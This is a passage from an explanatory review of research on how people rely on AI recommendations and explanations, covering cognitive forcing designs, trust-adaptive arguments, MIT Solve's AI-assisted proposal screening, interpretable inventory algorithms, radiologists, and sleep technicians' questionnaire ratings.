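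By contrast, people given AI predictions with explanations did better than people with no help (*g* = 0.52). A developer who reported only this comparison could credit the explanations with a gain that comes almost entirely from the predictions.

### What goes into an average

An average near zero can mean that explanations do little anywhere, or that they help in some settings and do harm in others. Haag's data contain some of both. Five comparisons with results far from the average accounted for most of the variation beyond chance. The remaining studies were fairly consistent, with an average benefit of 0.10, so most experiments are compatible with a very small effect.

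The average also depends on the accuracy of the AI the researchers chose. If the explanations in the medical experiment kept the same effects on good and bad advice, they would add only 0.7 points with a 50% accurate AI, instead of 3.3, and would subtract 0.4 points with a 40% accurate one. These would appear in a meta-analysis as three different effects, even though people would have responded to the explanations in the same way.

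Putting every study on a common scale can also change how large their effects look relative to each other. Senoner and colleagues' heat maps raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 points in the factory and 4.7 points among radiologists. If the groups in each experiment were about equal in size, the published standard errors imply a *g* of roughly 1.0 for the factory workers and 0.5 for the radiologists. The factory effect is about 1.6 times as large in points but twice as large in *g*, because the workers' scores varied less. Neither scale reflects how serious an error is, so an extra defect caught on a circuit board counts the same as an extra correct guess about a car.

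Average performance also hides over-reliance. The radiology experiment would count as a clear success in a meta-analysis of accuracy, even though the radiologists accepted more of the AI's errors when they had heat maps. A pooled estimate of over-reliance would require studies to report results separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong.

### Who is better alone, and who gets feedback

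Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together beat either alone when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). They illustrate this with a study that used the same interface for different tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time on both fake hotel reviews and bird photographs. On the reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. On the photographs, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI.

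Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Another, simpler reason is that a very accurate AI leaves people few errors to catch. Suppose people accept 95% of an AI's correct answers on yes-or-no questions. If the AI is 60% accurate, they have to catch more than 7.5% of its errors to outperform it. If it is 90% accurate, they have to catch more than 45%.

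An explanation can therefore improve people's decisions and still leave them less accurate than the AI. The radiologists' plain accuracy rose by eight points but remained eleven points below the AI's.

Studies also differ in whether participants learn how they did. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analyzed the 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' review. Only ten had conditions that showed participants the correct answer after each case. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice, and participants had to judge the AI's explanations without finding out which ones had misled them.

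When people had explanations but no feedback, they did clearly worse than the better of the human or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (*g* = 0.30), although the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues suggest that people use feedback to learn when to believe an explanation.

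The positive estimate comes from only 24 results, and no study in the review randomly assigned feedback, so something else about those experiments could be responsible. The negative estimate compares people who had explanations with whichever performed better alone, the human or the AI, and not with people who had the same AI without explanations, so it does not show that removing the explanations would have helped.

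If Berger and colleagues are right, most experiments underestimate how much explanations could help someone who uses the same system every day. But scorers can learn this way from daily use only if they find out which answers were correct. A factory can test a circuit board after inspection, but a sleep laboratory has no equivalent test for an arousal.

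## Workflows meant to make scorers think again

A sleep laboratory can change how its technicians work with AI suggestions, even though it cannot tell them which ones were right. For example, it could show the suggestions only in a quality-control pass, or make technicians wait before accepting one. Researchers call such a step a *cognitive forcing function*, because it interrupts a quick, habitual judgement and prompts a more deliberate one. The idea comes from safety-critical fields such as medicine and aviation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) lists checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and having to consider another diagnosis before accepting the first as examples.

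If these steps work just as well without explanations, critical reflection depends more on the order and form of the work than on the reasons a scorer sees.

### Asking for advice, answering first, or waiting

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They suspected that people rarely study each explanation and instead form a general impression of the AI's competence. In their experiment, 199 online participants saw photographs of meals and had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, then choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavor. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognized and suggested replacements, with the carbohydrate reduction and flavor similarity of each. On a quarter of the meals, it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else.

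Some participants saw this advice and its explanation immediately, in some cases with a confidence value. Others used one of three forcing designs:

- On request: the advice appeared only if the participant clicked a button.
- Answer first: the participant chose without help, then saw the advice and could change the answer.
- Wait: the participant saw a message for 30 seconds that the AI was processing the image, and then the advice.

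The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove. The third row is calculated from the first two.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |

Forcing reduced agreement with the AI's wrong choices from 64% to 48%, but it did not raise overall accuracy. Accuracy rose 19 points on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong and fell about five points on the three quarters where it was right, so the changes nearly cancelled out. Even with forcing, people given wrong advice were far less accurate than people who had no AI.

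The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show which one to choose. All three came with explanations. The delay may have led people to read the explanation more carefully or just given them time to look at the photograph.

Buçinca and colleagues also report that forcing mostly helped people with a high need for cognition, who enjoy mental effort. This holds when a correct answer must include both the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement. But when the AI was wrong, both groups got better at finding the ingredient to remove, from 8% to 29% among people with a high need for cognition and from 9% to 26% among the others.

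Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the methods with positive effects on appropriate reliance. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-person experiment on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced.

### When answering first made over-reliance worse

Spillner and Ringe, who also led the Eurovision experiment, tested the answer-first design separately with colleagues in *Not All Trust is the Same* (2026). They recruited 300 people online, 298 of whom finished. Participants imagined working in a university's student support office and used 15 students' grades, family background and tuition debts to predict whether each would graduate or drop out. Half saw the AI's prediction from the start (one step), and half made their own prediction first (two steps). About half of each group also saw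 the three facts that best fitted the AI's prediction. The researchers had made the AI wrong about four of the students.

This design can separate the effect of the order of the work from the effect of the explanation. Answering first significantly increased agreement with the AI's wrong predictions, multiplying the odds by about 1.6. Explanations had no significant effect on over-reliance in either workflow.

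In the published averages, participants agreed with 73.3% of the AI's predictions and finished with 73% accuracy. By the formula for yes-or-no scores, they must have accepted about 82% of its correct predictions and 51% of its wrong ones. An odds ratio of 1.6 centered on 51% corresponds to a rise in acceptance of wrong predictions from roughly 45% with one step to 56% with two. Overall agreement rose by only three or four points, about as much as accepting those extra wrong predictions would add, so the second step does not seem to have made people accept many more correct predictions.

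Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already spent time on a first answer were more open to the AI's view afterwards. The experiment did not test this explanation. Alternatively, advice may feel more like a correction when it arrives after an answer. The result also depends on only four wrong predictions, the same for everyone, so four different students might have produced a smaller effect.

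Earlier comparisons cited in the paper favored a two-step workflow, in which people answer before seeing the AI's output. Veterinary radiologists who gave their own reading first agreed with the AI less often, and in another study people performed better when they answered first. Neither result necessarily conflicts with more over-reliance, since it may not show up in overall agreement or average performance.

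The experiment also found a correlation of only 0.25 between participants' answers to a trust questionnaire and how often they agreed with the AI, so trust accounted for about 6% of the variation in agreement. Agreement includes cases where a person and the AI gave the same answer from the start, but trust had the same correlation with how often people in the two-step group switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing with it.

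Explanations raised average trust from 3.20 to 3.34 on a five-point scale in the two-step workflow and lowered it from 3.25 to 3.09 in the one-step workflow. A developer who tested explanations in only one workflow could therefore misjudge their effect on trust in the other.

### Explanations that depend on the scorer's trust

A forcing function usually applies equally to every case. Srinivasan and Thomason, in *Adjust for Trust*, instead intervened only when a person's trust in the AI was very low or very high. They tested this with lay people answering school science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from written symptoms. Each participant worked through 30 problems, answering each one before seeing the AI's answer and confidence value. After each problem, participants learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

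That rating helped predict what people did on the next problem. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

Across the experiments, the correlation between trust and switching to the AI's answer was between 0.80 and 0.95. Srinivasan and Thomason grouped all decisions by trust level and correlated the groups' averages, which removes most of the variation between individual people and decisions. Trust can predict the average well even if it predicts one person's decisions poorly, so these correlations are not directly comparable with the 0.25 in the student experiment.

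When trust was 4 or lower, the adaptive system added a short argument for the AI's answer. When trust was above 8, it added one or two reasons why the answer might be wrong. At moments of low trust, supporting arguments reduced "total inappropriate reliance" by 9% to 38%, depending on the task and the AI. At moments of high trust, counterarguments reduced it by 19% to 36%. Accuracy at these moments also improved by up to 20%.

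The measure behind the 38% figure adds the over-reliance rate to the under-reliance rate and covers only cases where the person and the AI first disagreed, so the figure does not mean that people made 38% fewer bad decisions. The range of 9% to 38% applies only to moments of low trust, and the largest improvements came from lay people working with an AI that overstated its confidence. Counterarguments helped less across all disagreements than at moments of high trust.

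The researchers assigned people to conditions at random, but an intervention can change how much someone trusts the AI on later problems. A comparison of only the moments of low trust may therefore involve different kinds of people and problems in each group.

Showing the arguments selectively worked better than showing them on every problem, and showing supporting arguments every time made the doctors less accurate. This is good evidence that timing matters, but it is less clear how much of the benefit came from the arguments themselves, because participants who saw a supporting argument also had to wait 15 seconds before giving a final answer.

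Another experiment with the science questions tested pauses without any added argument. Making people wait ten seconds after seeing the advice reduced inappropriate reliance and improved accuracy when their trust was high. When trust was low, a ten-second message that the AI was thinking, shown before the advice, did not help. A pause alone can therefore make people examine advice they would otherwise accept too easily, but people who distrust the AI seem to need a reason to reconsider.

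A clinic would struggle to copy this system. Participants rated their trust after every problem, which few technicians would tolerate for a hundred suggestions a night. Srinivasan and Thomason also tried estimating trust from the AI's record and people's earlier answers, but their best estimate correlated with the ratings at only 0.51, and no method identified moments of high or low trust with an F1 above 0.50. Participants also learned the correct answer after each problem, which gave them a basis for adjusting their trust.

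### Evidence without a recommendation

A more radical approach is to remove the suggested score, so that there is no recommendation to over-rely on. In Evaluative AI, which Miller proposed in 2023, the system gives evidence for and against each option, and the person chooses what to look at and makes the decision.

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, tested this with 375 people in Germany. Each participant read 20 facts about each of four people, such as age and whether they had a degree, and estimated the probability that each person earned more than the median income. Kornowicz measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimated probability and the outcome (1 for above the median, 0 for below). Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

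| Help | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only, always visible | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request, no recommendation | 0.230 | 52 |

The group that represented Miller's proposal was the least accurate, although the overall test found no significant difference in accuracy among the five groups. Its accuracy was about three standard errors below that of the group given only a recommendation, so the proposal may have reduced accuracy. But choosing the best and worst of five groups to compare exaggerates the gap, and each person made only four estimates.

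Only 57 of the 91 people in the on-request group opened both sides of the evidence every time, even though accurate estimates could earn them a bonus of up to £6.

The evidence was also limited to the model's own weights for each fact, sorted into those that raised its estimate and those that lowered it. This display hides the recommendation but still shows what the model based it on, and gives people nothing from outside the model to check. The raters in Jain and colleagues' experiment, who did benefit from evidence without a verdict, saw quotations from other sources.

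An earlier test by Le and colleagues, which Kornowicz describes, had more positive results. People who judged whether house prices were low, medium or high made better decisions when they saw evidence for each option, and took no longer. They had only six facts to consider, and some of the evidence was visible from the start.

### What a second look can find

A forcing function may give people time and a reason to look again but no new knowledge, which would explain much of the disagreement. In the meal experiment, a second look could reveal the error because the AI's list left out an ingredient visible in the photograph. People can't tell from a student's grades that the AI is wrong about whether the student will graduate, so thinking longer about such a case may only make them less sure of their own answer.

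Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, found a similar limit for explanations. They asked 200 people to match short biographies to one of five professions, and measured the difficulty of each biography by how much people disagreed about it without AI. If *a* is the share who chose the most popular answer, then:

difficulty = 1 − (a − 0.2) ÷ 0.8

Highlighting the words that influenced the AI made people less likely to agree with its wrong answers on easy biographies, but this benefit disappeared as difficulty rose. On the hardest biographies, people who saw the highlights agreed with wrong answers slightly more often. Difficulty ranges from 0, when everyone agrees, to 1, when the answers are spread evenly over the five professions.

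This difficulty differs from that of the large mazes in Vasconcelos and colleagues' experiments, which took more effort but had one clear solution. Extra time helps with a large maze, but not necessarily with a biography that fits two professions equally well. Arousal scoring can be difficult in both ways. A technician who pages too quickly may overlook an event, and a pause could help with that. But experts who study the same few seconds carefully still disagree about whether an arousal occurred.

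Experts should benefit more from a second look because they have more knowledge to compare the advice with. The doctors did benefit from adaptive arguments, but in the student experiment, people who said they knew the subject well relied on wrong advice about as much as others did. However, those participants rated their own knowledge, and because they were paid the same whether they were right or wrong, they had little reason to use it.

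A first answer can also anchor scorers, making them resist both good and bad advice. This did not always happen in the student experiment, where participants gave up their first answer in 35% of disagreements and the two-step group followed more wrong advice than the one-step group.

The sleep technicians' quality-control pass is also a two-step workflow. Kraft and colleagues found that it brought total counts closer to the clinical standard, although most of the technicians preferred help from the start. Anchoring may explain why the technicians rarely deleted their own marks, but they still accepted false suggestions. Adding a mark may not feel like changing an answer, because a technician who passes over a stretch of recording has not written "no arousal" there.

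A pass could prompt technicians to reconsider their own marks, as well as arousals they may have missed, if the software also flagged marks that the AI does not support. Kraft and colleagues did not test such a display. Technicians might use it to delete correct marks merely because the AI had missed those arousals.

### What the extra thought costs

People in the student experiment took an average of 16.4 minutes with two steps and 13.8 with one. The increase is modest for 15 cases, but a sleep recording contains many more. The software made 210 suggestions on the two quality-control recordings, or about 105 for every three hours of sleep. Waiting ten seconds before accepting or dismissing each suggestion would add about 17 minutes per recording, and waiting 30 seconds would add about 52. With opaque help from the start, technicians typically needed 18 minutes for the whole task.

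Forcing also leads people to refuse some good advice. In the meal experiment, forcing raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about five when the AI was right. If these effects stayed the same, forcing would reduce average accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 79% of the time (19 ÷ 24). Forcing could still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong suggestion does more harm than refusing a correct one.

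Both drawbacks would be smaller if the software interrupted people only on selected cases. Buçinca and colleagues propose using forcing only where it is likely to improve the decision, and Spillner and colleagues suggest asking for a first answer only when the AI's confidence is low. The sleep software already calculates a confidence value for each suggestion, so it could require a pause only for those just above its threshold. However, technicians would then get no prompt to reconsider wrong suggestions with high confidence values.

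## Evidence from working organisations

MIT Solve, a program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that funds social entrepreneurs, rejects about half of its applicants at a first screening. Its staff have only a few minutes for each application, and they rarely find out whether an idea they rejected would have worked. Studies in organizations like this one show how people use AI suggestions under time pressure, when the result affects colleagues and applicants.

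### Forty-eight proposals for a health challenge

In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues tested whether written reasons help with this screening. They ran a field experiment from April to June 2024 with 72 experts (MIT Solve staff, judges and affiliates) and 156 community screeners, most of them business undergraduates. The participants screened 48 real proposals, drawn at random from 531 entries to a challenge on fair access to health care.

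Each person worked under two of three conditions: no recommendation, an opaque recommendation that gave only a pass or fail on each criterion, and the same recommendation with a rationale of around 200 words per criterion. The recommendations came from an April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, which is now several generations old.

A proposal had to meet all five criteria to pass. Staff regarded three as objective: whether the proposal had reached the prototype stage, addressed the challenge and depended on technology. They regarded two as subjective: whether the application was complete and intelligible, and whether it was good enough to be worth an outside reviewer's time.

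The researchers made the AI strict because MIT Solve wanted to screen out more than half of the entries. They told it to reject any proposal that did not clearly meet a criterion and set a pass mark of 75% on each criterion. The AI passed 42% of the proposals. Screeners passed 68% without help, 62% with opaque recommendations and 57% with rationales.

The table shows how often screeners reached the same verdict as the AI. The figures for the two kinds of help are the unaided rates plus the estimated effects.

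| AI's recommendation | No help | Opaque | With rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail on an objective criterion | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Fail on a subjective criterion | 24% | 44% | 56% |

Rationales made a clear difference only when the AI recommended failing a proposal on subjective grounds. This effect is barely visible in overall agreement with the AI, which was 73% with opaque recommendations and 75% with rationales.

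The persuasion account would predict this pattern. A screener can check in the application whether a prototype exists but cannot look up whether a proposal deserves a reviewer's time, so an argument has more influence on the second judgement. Agreement on subjective failures also had more room to rise. Unaided screeners rarely failed the proposals that the AI failed on subjective grounds, whereas opaque recommendations alone had already brought agreement on objective failures above 80%.

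Experts were about as susceptible as community screeners to the effect of rationales on subjective failures. When the AI recommended passing a proposal, however, rationales mainly swayed the community screeners.

### A thousand words in two and a half minutes

Unlike the sleep technicians, the screeners in this experiment took no longer with explanations than without them. They had a limit of two and a half minutes per proposal, and most people would need about four minutes to read five 200-word rationales. Any time screeners spent on the rationales left less time for the proposal itself.

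This makes the experiment a realistic test of a rushed first screening, but it shows little about what people would do with rationales if they had time to check them.

Lane and colleagues also recorded mouse clicks as a sign of how closely people examined a proposal. Their regression does not support their claim that closer engagement led people with rationales to override the AI more often when it recommended failing a proposal on objective criteria. Among unaided screeners, more clicking was associated with fewer passes on these proposals (coefficient −0.394). With rationales, the association was weaker (about −0.109) but still negative, so people who clicked more were still, if anything, more likely to agree with the AI that the proposal should fail.

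Clicks are also hard to interpret as evidence of critical reflection. Someone who has already decided to disagree with the AI may click around looking for support, and someone who reads one page carefully may hardly click.

### How the verdict on quality changed

It is less clear whether rationales led to better decisions, and Lane and colleagues have changed their answer over three versions of the paper. In the earliest version, MIT Solve judges rated the quality of all 48 proposals, and the researchers compared the ratings of proposals that screeners passed with those of proposals they failed. A larger gap means that screeners were better at identifying the proposals the judges rated highly.

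| Rated quality | Gap, no help | Gap, opaque | Gap, with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Innovativeness | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Feasibility | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Impact | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

Opaque recommendations and rationales both widened the gap on every measure. The figures do not show that either was better than the other, although the early version concludes that opaque recommendations were. The largest difference between the two is 0.065 points, about the size of its standard error.

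The conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), concludes more cautiously that both kinds of help beat unaided screening and that rationales added nothing to quality. Lane and colleagues also found that screeners agreed with the AI more when its rationales were persuasive and consistent across the criteria. Consistency is weak evidence that the rationales are correct, because one model wrote all five for each proposal from the same application, and one error about the idea could appear in all five.

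The 2026 revision is more negative about rationales. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes its conclusion that opaque recommendations "improve decision quality, whereas narrative explanations do not". Wright reports that rationales substantially increased false negatives, which are proposals that screeners rejected but an independent expert panel would have advanced. Screeners also made fewer "productive overrides", in which a person correctly rejects the AI's recommendation. De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026) draw on the same revision in *Innovating with Generative AI*.

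The rationale condition was better than no AI in the early version but showed no improvement in the revision, although the experiment still had the same 228 participants. The change may come from the reference standard, which was average quality ratings in the early version and the panel's view of which proposals should advance in the revision. Rejecting a fairly good proposal lowers a screener's score only slightly on the first measure but counts as a full error on the second. In the sleep study, too, the benefit of AI help depended on which answer key the researchers used.

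Opaque recommendations have performed well in all three versions. The harm from rationales is less certain, but the table of verdicts shows how it could arise. The AI failed 17 of the 48 proposals on subjective grounds, and rationales raised screeners' agreement with those verdicts by 11.5 percentage points. A typical screener would therefore reject about two more of the 48 proposals with rationales than with opaque recommendations. The extra rejections improve accuracy only if the AI is right in more than half of such cases, and unaided screeners disagreed with it about three quarters of the time.

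De Freitas and colleagues recommend withholding AI rationales when people screen ideas. That seems sensible when the AI is strict and the first round is hurried, with no later chance to recover a wrongly rejected idea. A fraud team might prefer the opposite balance, wrongly flagging more cases to miss fewer frauds, because an unnecessary investigation may cost much less than a missed fraud.

### What MIT Solve did next

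MIT Solve has since used AI in its actual screening. The tool, described in MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?*, estimates each application's probability of passing and sorts it into "Pass", "Fail" or "To Review". It mainly helps staff decide where to spend their time.

In 2025, the program received more than 2,900 applications. Reviewing them by hand would have taken over 190 hours, or about four minutes each. MIT Solve's *Generative AI for Philanthropic Workflows* reports that the tool halved screening time while maintaining evaluation quality, and that novice reviewers benefited most. It also warns that persuasive rationales may lead reviewers to dismiss unconventional ideas with high potential.

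This is the organization's account of its own tool, and the time savings cannot be attributed to transparency, because sorting applications into three groups would save time even if nobody saw the reasons for the recommendations.

### Why people overrule an algorithm they understand

Seeing how an algorithm works can also make people follow it less. In *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making*, DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) report a field experiment at a large multinational fashion company, where employees decide how much stock to send to each store. The employees overruled an interpretable algorithm more often than an uninterpretable one.

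DeStefano and colleagues suggest that employees who could follow the algorithm's logic believed they could spot and correct its mistakes. An employee might see that it used last month's sales and raise the quantity because a holiday was coming. With the uninterpretable algorithm, employees could see no logic to correct and relied instead on its reputation in the company. In an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, Brown likewise reports that people's views of a recommendation depend on what they know about how the model works and how it was created.

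The employees may sometimes have been right to intervene, since they could know things about a store that the algorithm did not account for. But the researchers argue that interpretability can lower performance, which would mean that many of these corrections reflected under-reliance on the algorithm.

Unlike most studies of explanations, this one used a model that was itself interpretable. Its main weakness as a test of transparency is that the interpretable and uninterpretable algorithms could recommend different quantities. Employees may have accepted the uninterpretable one more often partly because its recommendations looked more sensible. The study also predates ChatGPT, and its results may not apply to assistants that give explanations in fluent prose.

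A laboratory experiment avoids the problem of comparing two algorithms. In *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024), Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues had 609 online participants run an imaginary bread store. Most of them received suggestions from the same algorithm for 30 rounds. In each round they chose how many loaves to order, saw the algorithm's suggestion and then kept their own number or switched. The groups that received suggestions differed only in the information they were given about the algorithm.

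| Information about the algorithm | Followed it, stable demand | Followed it, variable demand | Followed it, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| General description only (opaque) | 40.1% | 50.1% | 45.2% |
| Why it works as it does | 41.7% | 50.8% | 46.5% |
| How it calculates, step by step | 29.9% | 46.1% | 37.9% |
| Both why and how | 33.5% | 37.8% | 35.7% |
| Its running profit beside the participant's | 41.2% | 54.8% | 48.2% |

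(The paper prints 39.9% as the overall figure for the step-by-step group, but the group's results for stable and variable demand give 37.9%, which also fits the published significance tests.)

Participants followed the algorithm less when they could see how it made its calculations. The drop was significant for the group that saw both explanations and borderline for the group that saw only the steps. Ignoring it was usually a mistake, because participants would have earned about 10% more on average by always following the algorithm.

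Altintas and colleagues call the cause "computational overconfidence", meaning that people who see the calculation think they can do it better. The fashion company's explanation is very similar. Alternatively, a calculation shown as a simple decision tree may look less impressive than people had imagined. Both explanations predict that people will follow the algorithm less, so the rates in the table do not show which is correct.

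The contrast with MIT Solve probably has to do with what people saw. A rationale gives reasons why one particular proposal should fail, and a screener in a hurry can adopt them as their own. A step-by-step calculation shows a procedure without giving reasons for or against today's order, and people who think they understand a procedure are tempted to adjust it. An organization that wants to know whether "explanations" increase reliance therefore has to specify which kind it means.

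### Radiologists who questioned an opaque tool

Both field experiments measured what people did with a recommendation, but not how they evaluated it. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina studied this evaluation in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022). They observed radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital who used AI tools to help diagnose breast and lung cancer and estimate children's bone age. The tools were opaque and predate today's language models.

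In all three departments, the AI's results often differed from the radiologist's first judgement and came without explanation, which made radiologists less certain. Only those diagnosing lung cancer consistently took the results into account in their final judgements. They questioned each result, went back to the scan and tried to relate what the AI had flagged to what they could see. Radiologists in the other two departments did not develop this habit, and the AI contributed little to their decisions.

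The lung radiologists reflected critically without any explanation from the AI, supplying the missing reasons themselves. This takes time, because a radiologist who has already read a scan has to examine part of it again whenever the AI disagrees, while other patients' scans are waiting. A tool bought to speed up diagnosis can therefore slow it down, especially for radiologists who use it conscientiously. Observation alone cannot show how long the same scans would have taken without the tool, or how many diagnoses the extra work improved.

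It also cannot show why only one department developed the habit, because the three departments had different tools, diseases and staff. Perhaps a suspicious spot on a lung scan is easier to re-examine than an estimate of bone age, which is a single number for a whole hand. If so, the lung radiologists questioned the AI because they had something to check, and an explanation might have helped the bone-age group more.

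The hospital study involves accountability, which the other studies mostly lack. A radiologist signs a diagnosis and may have to defend it to a surgeon or a court. The MIT Solve screeners received course credit or a payment of about $15 to $20 regardless of how well they judged. About 62 people screened each proposal, compared with two in the normal process, so each verdict had little influence. The sessions lasted at most 90 minutes, which is too short to form the kind of habit that distinguished the three hospital departments. Someone who expects to answer for a rejection might check a rationale more carefully, or might welcome it as a ready-made defense.

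### Errors that an organization never sees

Working organizations also have trouble learning from their own results because they see only some of their errors. MIT Solve's outside judges score only the applications that pass the first screening. They will notice a weak application that gets through, but they never see a strong one that a screener rejected because of a convincing rationale. The records would then show better applications reaching the judges and less of their time wasted, even if the program was losing its most original applicants.

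Some errors in stock allocation are similarly hard to detect. A store with too many coats has to mark them down, but a store that sells out does not record how many more customers would have bought one. An employee who cuts the algorithm's recommended quantity may see the coats sell out and conclude that the cut was right. In radiology, a biopsy can soon reveal a false alarm, but a missed cancer may not show up until a much later scan.

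Lane and colleagues could look for wrongly rejected proposals only because judges rated all 48, including those that most screeners would have turned away. An organization could do the same on a small scale by sending the judges a random sample of its rejected applications. If its software also showed rationales for only a random half of all applications, it could use the sample to check whether the rationales were causing screeners to reject good ideas. The judges would have to spend some time on this, mostly on applications that deserved to fail.

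## What scorers report in questionnaires

At the end of the sleep study, Kraft and colleagues asked the eight technicians to rate both versions of the software on five qualities. The transparent version scored higher on all five.

| Average rating out of 10 | Opaque | Transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 7.4 | 9.0 |
| Trust in the AI's predictions | 7.3 | 8.8 |
| Comfort in working with the AI | 7.8 | 9.1 |
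| Ease of validation | 7.8 | 8.8 |
| Enjoyment | 7.0 | 9.0 |

Seven of the eight also said they could imagine using the system in a sleep laboratory, two as it was and five with minor changes. The eighth wanted major changes.

The technicians' F1 was only about 3% higher with the transparent display, so the case for transparency in this study depends largely on these answers. Kraft and colleagues conclude that explanations are a prerequisite for clinical adoption. But they asked about adopting the whole system, including a web interface that the technicians liked (7.9 for usability). They did not ask whether anyone would use the opaque version by itself, and that version also averaged at least 7 for every quality.

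Most of the changes technicians wanted had little to do with explanations. Six found the shaded stretches too wide, and four wanted a higher threshold, which would produce fewer suggestions.

### Easier to check, but slower

All eight technicians said that the explanations helped them validate the AI's suggestions, although scoring with explanations took about twice as long. In quality control, the extra time was roughly 16 seconds per suggestion. A task can feel easier and still take longer, and a technician might well find it easier to spend those seconds looking at marked signals than to search the recording without guidance.

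Explanations may instead have made technicians feel sooner that they had checked enough. A technician who sees dots on a burst of muscle activity has a reason to accept the suggestion and may stop looking. The ratings do not show whether this happened or whether technicians checked better, and the published figures do not show how many false suggestions they accepted with each display. It is therefore unknown whether the checks that felt easier also caught more errors.

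The technicians also rated each element of the transparent display separately. On average, they rated the running trace of the model's confidence (8.5) and the dots on the signals (8.4) highest, followed by the chart of each signal's overall importance (7.1), the mark at the most likely starting point (6.9), and the bar showing confidence in the selected event (6.5). The trace and the bar come from the same confidence values, so technicians apparently preferred seeing how the model's confidence rose and fell to seeing only its peak.

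### "Completely understandable"

Every technician described the explanations as completely understandable, though "partially" and "little" were also options. They rated the explanations' plausibility at 8.5. Yet in the chart of overall importance, breathing and pulse ranked above the brain waves that the clinical rules require.

The technicians may have meant only that they could read the display. During training, they were given a text explaining what the dots, lines and colors stood for. Saying that they understood why the model made its suggestions would be a much stronger claim, and nobody tested it. One test would be to show technicians new stretches of a recording and ask which ones the software would mark.

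The high plausibility rating could also be reasonable. Breathing problems often cause arousals, so a technician may accept a change in breathing as a good clue to where an arousal might be, then look at the brain waves to decide. The chart's lower rating of 7.1 may reflect some doubts about the ranking.

Kraft and colleagues knew their method might produce some unfaithful explanations, and saw this as a chance to find out whether participants would notice. But they did not establish which explanations were unfaithful, so a plausibility rating of 8.5 could mean that the explanations were good or that the technicians missed their flaws.

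### How much weight eight people's ratings can bear

With eight people, a few high ratings can change an average a lot. If everyone answered in whole numbers, the averages for ease of validation correspond to totals of 62 and 70, a difference of eight points. All eight technicians could have rated the transparent version one point higher, or two could have rated it four points higher while the rest saw no difference. If the two versions were equally easy to check, all eight technicians would prefer the same one by chance in only about one in 128 such studies. A preference among only two would be very weak evidence of a difference. Kraft and colleagues report no significance tests for the ratings.

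Someone who enjoys using a tool is also likely to call it useful and trustworthy, so the five ratings in the table are not independent evidence and may largely reflect one general preference.

The technicians gave these ratings only once, at the end of the study, so they had to remember four rounds of scoring. The questionnaire asked them to compare two versions it called "Black Box" and "transparent White Box", names that suggest the second is better. They had also just spent hours with a moderator from the study, which may have made their ratings more generous. They rated their overall satisfaction with the study at 9.4.

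Technicians can see whether explanations are on the screen, but researchers can keep them from knowing that two versions are being compared. If half the technicians used only the opaque version and half only the transparent one, none of them would know which version the researchers hoped would do better. This design would require many more participants, because people differ in how generously they rate things.

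Greater accuracy also does not explain why the technicians trusted the transparent version more. They could not see the AI's scores, but they trusted it more on the recordings where it did worse by the clinical standard.

Six of the eight technicians said that the transparent AI had influenced their decisions, and five said this of the opaque AI. But all eight had more marks after seeing the AI's suggestions than before, by 16 to 99 marks across the two quality-control recordings combined. Some technicians probably underestimated the AI's influence, although a second look alone might have produced a few of the extra marks.

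### How researchers build a trust scale

Kraft and colleagues measured the appeal and usability of their software with an established questionnaire, but they asked only one question about trust in each version, which left people to decide for themselves what trust means. One technician might rate how often the AI is right, while another might rate how safe it feels to skip the stretches it left unshaded.

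A trust scale averages the answers to several narrower questions or statements, called items. *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively* (2024) started with 33 items and used factor analysis, which looks for groups of items whose ratings rise and fall together. The analysis found two groups. Eighteen items measured cognitive trust, which is roughly a belief that the AI is competent and reliable, and nine measured affective trust, which is more like an emotional bond.

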